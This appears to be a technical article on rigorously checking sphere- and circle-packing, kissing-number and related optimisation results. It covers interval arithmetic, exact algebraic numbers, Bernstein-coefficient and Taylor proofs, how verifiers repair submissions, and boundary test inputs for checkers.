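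If the second centre moves to (√½, √½), it is exactly 1 away from the first. With two decimals, the squared distance lies between 0.98 and 1.02, and with four, between 0.9998 and 1.0004. More digits narrow the interval, but as long as anything is rounded, it normally extends both below and above 1, so it is compatible with a gap, a contact and an overlap. An interval proves equality only if it shrinks to a single point, as it does for centres (0, 0) and (1, 0), where nothing needs rounding.

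An interval test can return feasible, infeasible or undecided. A checker that rejects undecided cases never accepts an invalid construction, but it also rejects most constructions with contacts.

### Cell by cell

Interval arithmetic can also prove a strict inequality for infinitely many positions at once. In *The number of touching pairs of congruent sphere packings in Euclidean 3-space*, Strachan (2026) proved that n equal balls have at most 3n − 6 touching pairs when n is 6, 7, 8 or 9. Earlier lists of candidate arrangements came from floating-point programs, and Strachan warns that rounding errors may have left them incomplete.

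The proof rules out certain patterns of contacts. In one, four balls of diameter 1, centred at a, b, c and d, all touch one another. A fifth ball, centred at e, touches the balls at a and b, and a sixth, centred at f, touches the balls at c and d. Strachan shows that the fifth and sixth balls can't touch each other.

With a and b at (0, 0, ±½), the centre of e lies on a circle and depends on one angle s:

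e(s) = (½√3 cos s, ½√3 sin s, 0).

Its squared distance from a is ¾ + ¼ = 1 for every s, so the contacts follow from the formula and need no interval check. A second angle t gives the position of f.

A single interval for all angles would give bounds on the distance that are far too wide, since cos s ranges from −1 to 1, so Strachan divides the pairs of angles into 240 × 240 = 57,600 cells, each 1.5° wide in both directions. For each cell, the program first tests whether e and f could both be at least 1 away from a, b, c and d. If so, it computes a lower bound on the distance between e and f and confirms that the bound is above 1.

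The first test involves boundary cases because e may touch c. Intervals can't settle these cases, but the program can keep every undecided cell and check it anyway. Keeping these cells does no harm here because e and f are never close to touching. A calculation by hand gives a smallest distance of 5/3, and each centre moves by less than 0.023 within one cell.

### Exact arithmetic and its cost

Every floating-point number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two. A program can therefore check a stored circle packing exactly by comparing (x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² with (r₁ + r₂)² in whole-number arithmetic. The squares have about twice as many digits as the coordinates, which a computer handles easily. Longer calculations are slower because denominators multiply, as in 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 = 71/105.

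Contacts often produce square roots, which fractions can't represent. A program can store such a number as a polynomial with integer coefficients, together with an interval that contains exactly one of the polynomial's roots. Roots of such polynomials are called algebraic numbers.

Take √2 + √3 and √(5 + 2√6), both about 3.1463. Intervals alone can't show that they are equal. But the square of each is 5 + 2√6, so both satisfy

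x⁴ − 10x² + 1 = 0.

The four roots of this equation are about ±0.318 and ±3.146, so only one lies between 3 and 4. Both numbers are roots in that interval, so they are equal. The interval was enough to prove this because exact algebra had already reduced the possible values to four.

The degree of the polynomial needed grows quickly. The sum √2 + √3 needs a polynomial of degree 4, and adding √5 raises the degree to 8. For the sum of the square roots of the first twenty primes, the degree is 1,048,576. In a circle packing with dozens of contacts, each pair of touching circles contributes a quadratic equation, and each equation can double the degree. Shrinking the radii slightly avoids these polynomials because fractions are then enough, but this isn't possible for kissing configurations.

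### Exact identities for contacts, intervals for the rest

The 25-dimensional kissing configuration of Yang and colleagues shows how to divide the work. All its points have length 2, so the dot product of two points may be at most 2. The layer of 552 points that they moved to make room for a new point Q has positions of the form

(r + an, b), with a = √3/2 + √2/4 and b = (√6 − 2)/4.

Here n is a fixed vector of length 1, r is perpendicular to n and differs from point to point, and b is the last coordinate. The new point is Q = (√3 n, −1). Its dot product with any moved point is

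√3a − b = (3/2 + √6/4) − (√6/4 − 1/2) = 2.

The terms with √6 cancel, so all 552 points touch Q exactly. Rounded intervals would have left every one of these contacts undecided.

Many of the remaining pairs have slack. They include more than 1.1 million pairs that each consist of a moved point and one of 2,030 unchanged points outside the layer. For these, intervals with 192 binary digits (about 58 decimal digits) gave upper bounds below 2.

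Yang and colleagues also prove a shortcut that depends on the constraints being non-strict. The layer can move along a circle of positions (c, d), and each fixed point restricts (c, d) to one side of a line. To find out whether any position satisfies every restriction, it is enough to test the points where the circle crosses one of the lines, plus one further point. This is enough because no restriction changes from true to false between neighbouring crossings, and any restriction that holds just beside a crossing also holds at the crossing, since equality is allowed.

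With strict constraints, the same test can miss a solution. The lines c = 0 and d = 0 cross the circle c² + d² = 1 at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). If the restrictions are c ≤ 0 and d ≤ 0, the crossing (−1, 0) satisfies both. If they are c < 0 and d < 0, all four crossings fail, although (−0.6, −0.8) is a solution. A strict version of the program has to test a point inside each arc between neighboring crossings instead.

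### Proving that a function touches zero without crossing it

In *New Upper Bounds for Average Kissing Numbers*, Bockhaus and Glazyrin (2026) study the average number of other balls that each ball touches in a finite packing of balls of any sizes. They prove that in eight dimensions the supremum of this average over all such packings is 240. Larger and larger pieces of the E8 packing approach this value.

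The proof needs a polynomial f(t, u, v) that is never positive on a certain region. Here t is the cosine of the angle between two balls that touch the same central ball, and u and v encode the sizes of the two balls. To give a bound of exactly 240, f has to equal zero when all balls have the same size and t is one of the cosines that occur in E8 (−1, −½, 0 and ½), so the constraint f ≤ 0 has no slack at these points.

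Away from the zeros, a test of coefficients is enough. A quadratic in one variable shows how it works. Write it as

p(x) = b₀(1 − x)² + 2b₁x(1 − x) + b₂x².

For x between 0 and 1, the multipliers (1 − x)², 2x(1 − x) and x² are non-negative and add up to 1. So p(x) is a weighted average of b₀, b₁ and b₂, which are called its Bernstein coefficients. If none of them is positive, p is never positive on the interval. If any of them is positive, the program divides the interval into smaller pieces and repeats the test on each piece.

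This doesn't work around a zero. The function −(x − ⅓)² is never positive, but its coefficients are −1/9, 2/9 and −4/9, and the middle one is positive. On any smaller interval from l to r with ⅓ strictly inside, the middle coefficient is (⅓ − l)(r − ⅓), which is also positive. Repeated halving never places an endpoint at ⅓, so the program would keep halving forever. Bockhaus and Glazyrin map their region to a box. The zeros lie at 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 along a line through the middle of the box from one face to the opposite one.

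For pieces that contain a zero, they use derivatives. In one variable, Taylor's theorem gives

h(x) = h(p) + h′(p)(x − p) + ½h″(ξ)(x − p)²

for some ξ between p and x. If h(p) = 0, h′(p) = 0 and h″ is never positive on the piece, then h is never positive there either. For −(x − ⅓)² the second derivative is −2, so the proof is immediate. In three variables, all three first derivatives must be zero at p, and the function must not curve upwards in any direction anywhere in the piece. In matrix terms, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) must be negative semidefinite.

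The rule changes when the zero lies on the edge of the region. The function −x on the interval from 0 to 1 is zero at 0, where its slope is −1. A test that required a slope of zero would wrongly reject it. Bockhaus and Glazyrin require only that, throughout the piece, the function doesn't rise in the direction from the edge into the region. Along the edge, the first derivatives must still be zero at p and the function must not curve upwards. The cosine ½, where two neighbouring balls of equal size touch, is a zero of this kind.

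This requires exact zeros. If h(p) were 10⁻³⁰, the function would be positive at p and the claim would be false. The numerical solver returns floating-point matrices, so Bockhaus and Glazyrin rounded their entries to fractions while imposing the necessary equalities.

The matrices must be positive semidefinite, meaning that they have no negative eigenvalues, and this constraint has its own boundary. The equalities force the top left entry of one matrix to be zero, so the rest of its first row must be zero too. Otherwise the matrix would have a negative eigenvalue, as the matrix with rows (0, ε) and (ε, 1) does for any nonzero ε, because its determinant is −ε². A rounding error of 10⁻²⁰ in the first row of the matrix in the proof would therefore invalidate the proof.

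In the other dimensions, no exact zeros are needed. Bockhaus and Glazyrin constrained the solver's polynomial to stay below −ε for some small ε > 0, rounded it, and used only Bernstein coefficients to prove that the rounded polynomial is never positive. In three dimensions, this lowered the upper bound from 13.606 to 13.327.

### A hundred digits without a proof

In *An Improved Lower Bound for Packing 203 Equal Spheres*, Peng (2026) packs the spheres into a unit cube and raises the best known radius by about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷. A separate program recalculated all 20,503 pair constraints and 1,218 wall constraints with 100-digit arithmetic and found no violation. Peng describes this as numerical verification "rather than an interval-arithmetic proof". Calculating with more digits reduces the rounding error but doesn't prove a bound on it.

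In this case the missing proof would be easy to supply. The search placed spheres of radius 1 in a cube of side L = 11.344861302244816, which corresponds to a radius of 1/L, about 0.0881456346938, in the unit cube. Peng rounds this down and claims 0.088145634693. The smaller radius leaves gaps of at least 8 × 10⁻¹³ on all sides of the spheres, which turns every contact into a strict inequality, so interval arithmetic in ordinary double precision could prove the claim.

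The check may already be exact. If the saved coordinates have 15 decimals, as L does, their squared distances have 30, and 100-digit arithmetic computes them without rounding. Comparing the squared distances with 4, the square of the smallest allowed distance, would then be a proof.

### Moving an input onto the boundary

Some checkers repair an infeasible input instead of rejecting it. This is sound if the repaired object meets every constraint and the score is computed from that object.

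Sendov's conjecture states that if all of a polynomial's roots lie in the closed unit disc, then every root is within distance 1 of a critical point (a zero of the derivative). In the AlphaEvolve experiment, the score was the largest distance from any root to its nearest critical point. The scoring code moved any root that lay outside the disc onto the unit circle before computing the critical points. The constraint applies to each root separately, so moving one root can't make another violate it, and the repaired polynomial is valid.

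The code has to compute the critical points after it moves the roots into the disc. The polynomial with roots 3 and −1 has its critical point at 1. Moving the root 3 to 1 gives the roots 1 and −1, with a critical point at 0 and a score of 1. If the code had kept the old critical point, the root −1 would be at distance 2 from it, an apparent counterexample to the conjecture. If the problem excluded the edge of the disc, moving a root there would make the polynomial infeasible.

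Bianchi and colleagues describe a similar repair for kissing configurations on EinsteinArena. The verifier rescales every submitted vector to length 2 and then measures the overlaps. Rescaling is safe because only the directions matter and the overlap test comes afterwards. A vector of length zero has no direction, so it needs its own rule.

Rescaling is riskier in Erdős's minimum-overlap problem. The goal is to find a function h on the interval from 0 to 2, with values between 0 and 1 and an integral of 1, that overlaps as little as possible with shifted copies of 1 − h. The integral has to be fixed because h = 0 would otherwise be a solution with no overlap. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) trains a language model on one problem at a time, and its prompt for this problem gives the range as 0 ≤ h[i] ≤ 1, so both endpoints are allowed. According to Together AI, the EinsteinArena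 verifier normalises each submission so that its integral is 1.

Normalising can break the other condition. The table follows a function with four steps of width ½.

| Step | Values of h | Integral | Values between 0 and 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.75 | yes |
| Multiply by 4/3 | 1.333, 0.667, 0, 0 | 1 | no |
| Cut off values above 1 | 1, 0.667, 0, 0 | 0.833 | yes |

In the second row, 1 − h is negative on the first step, and the computed overlap at shift zero is −1/9. No feasible function has a negative overlap. A verifier that tests the range only before rescaling would miss the violation.

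The search program in *Aster* (2026), another system for automated discovery, goes on to the third row. It divides h by its integral and then cuts off values outside the range. A comment in the code describes these steps as guaranteeing both conditions, but whenever the cut removes something, the integral falls below 1. A penalty weight for the integral probably discourages this during the search. But if a verifier then normalises the result, it multiplies the values by 1.2 and pushes the first one above 1 again.

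If the integral is too small, a better repair is to rescale 1 − h. In the example, 1 − h has the values 0, 0.5, 1 and 1. Multiplying them by 0.8 gives 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8, so h becomes 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The integral of h is then 1, and every value is in range. If the integral is too large, scaling h down is safe. The checker should still test every condition after the repair and save the repaired function, since the submitted one may not be feasible.

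Bianchi and colleagues list scores of 0.380876 and 0.380871 for two successive records on this problem. Because the differences are so small, the final test needs to be strict about both conditions.

### Inputs for testing a checker

The table lists small inputs, all for circles in a unit square, that show how a checker treats its boundary. The first three use two circles whose centres, (0.375, 0.5) and (0.625, 0.5), are exactly 0.25 apart. "Non-strict" allows circles to touch each other, circles to touch the walls, and a radius to be zero, while "strict" forbids all three.

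| Input | Radii | Non-strict | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact contact | 0.125 and 0.125 | accept | reject |
| Smallest overlap | 0.125 and 0.125 + 2⁻⁵⁵ | reject | reject |
| Smallest gap | 0.125 and 0.125 − 2⁻⁵⁶ | accept | accept |
| Degenerate object: one circle at (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | accept, score 0 | reject |
| Known optimum: one circle at (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | accept, score 0.5 | reject |

Double precision stores all these numbers exactly, so a wrong answer comes from the checker, not the input. The second and third rows change one radius by the smallest possible step. In both cases the computed sum of the radii rounds to 0.25. A floating-point test for "at most" therefore accepts the overlap, and a test for "less than" rejects the gap. A checker with a stated tolerance may accept the overlap on purpose, but its users should know that it does.

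A solved case can also test the search and the checker together. For two circles the best sum is 2 − √2, about 0.5857864, so if a search reports a larger sum, beyond rounding error, the excess comes from a tolerance or a bug.

Another useful degenerate input is "not a number", the value that floating-point arithmetic returns for 0/0. Every "less than" or "greater than" comparison with it is false. A checker that rejects only when r₁ + r₂ > d will therefore accept a circle with this value as its radius, although it should reject the circle whether the constraint is strict or non-strict.

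For kissing configurations in three dimensions, only a non-strict checker should accept the twelve cannonball vectors. Both kinds should accept (0, ±2, ±3) and its cyclic rearrangements, which have slack, and reject any list that contains the same vector twice or the zero vector. The zero vector is easy to overlook because its dot product with every other vector is 0. It passes Lin's test for pairs of integer vectors, for example, so a program that uses this test must also check that no vector is zero.
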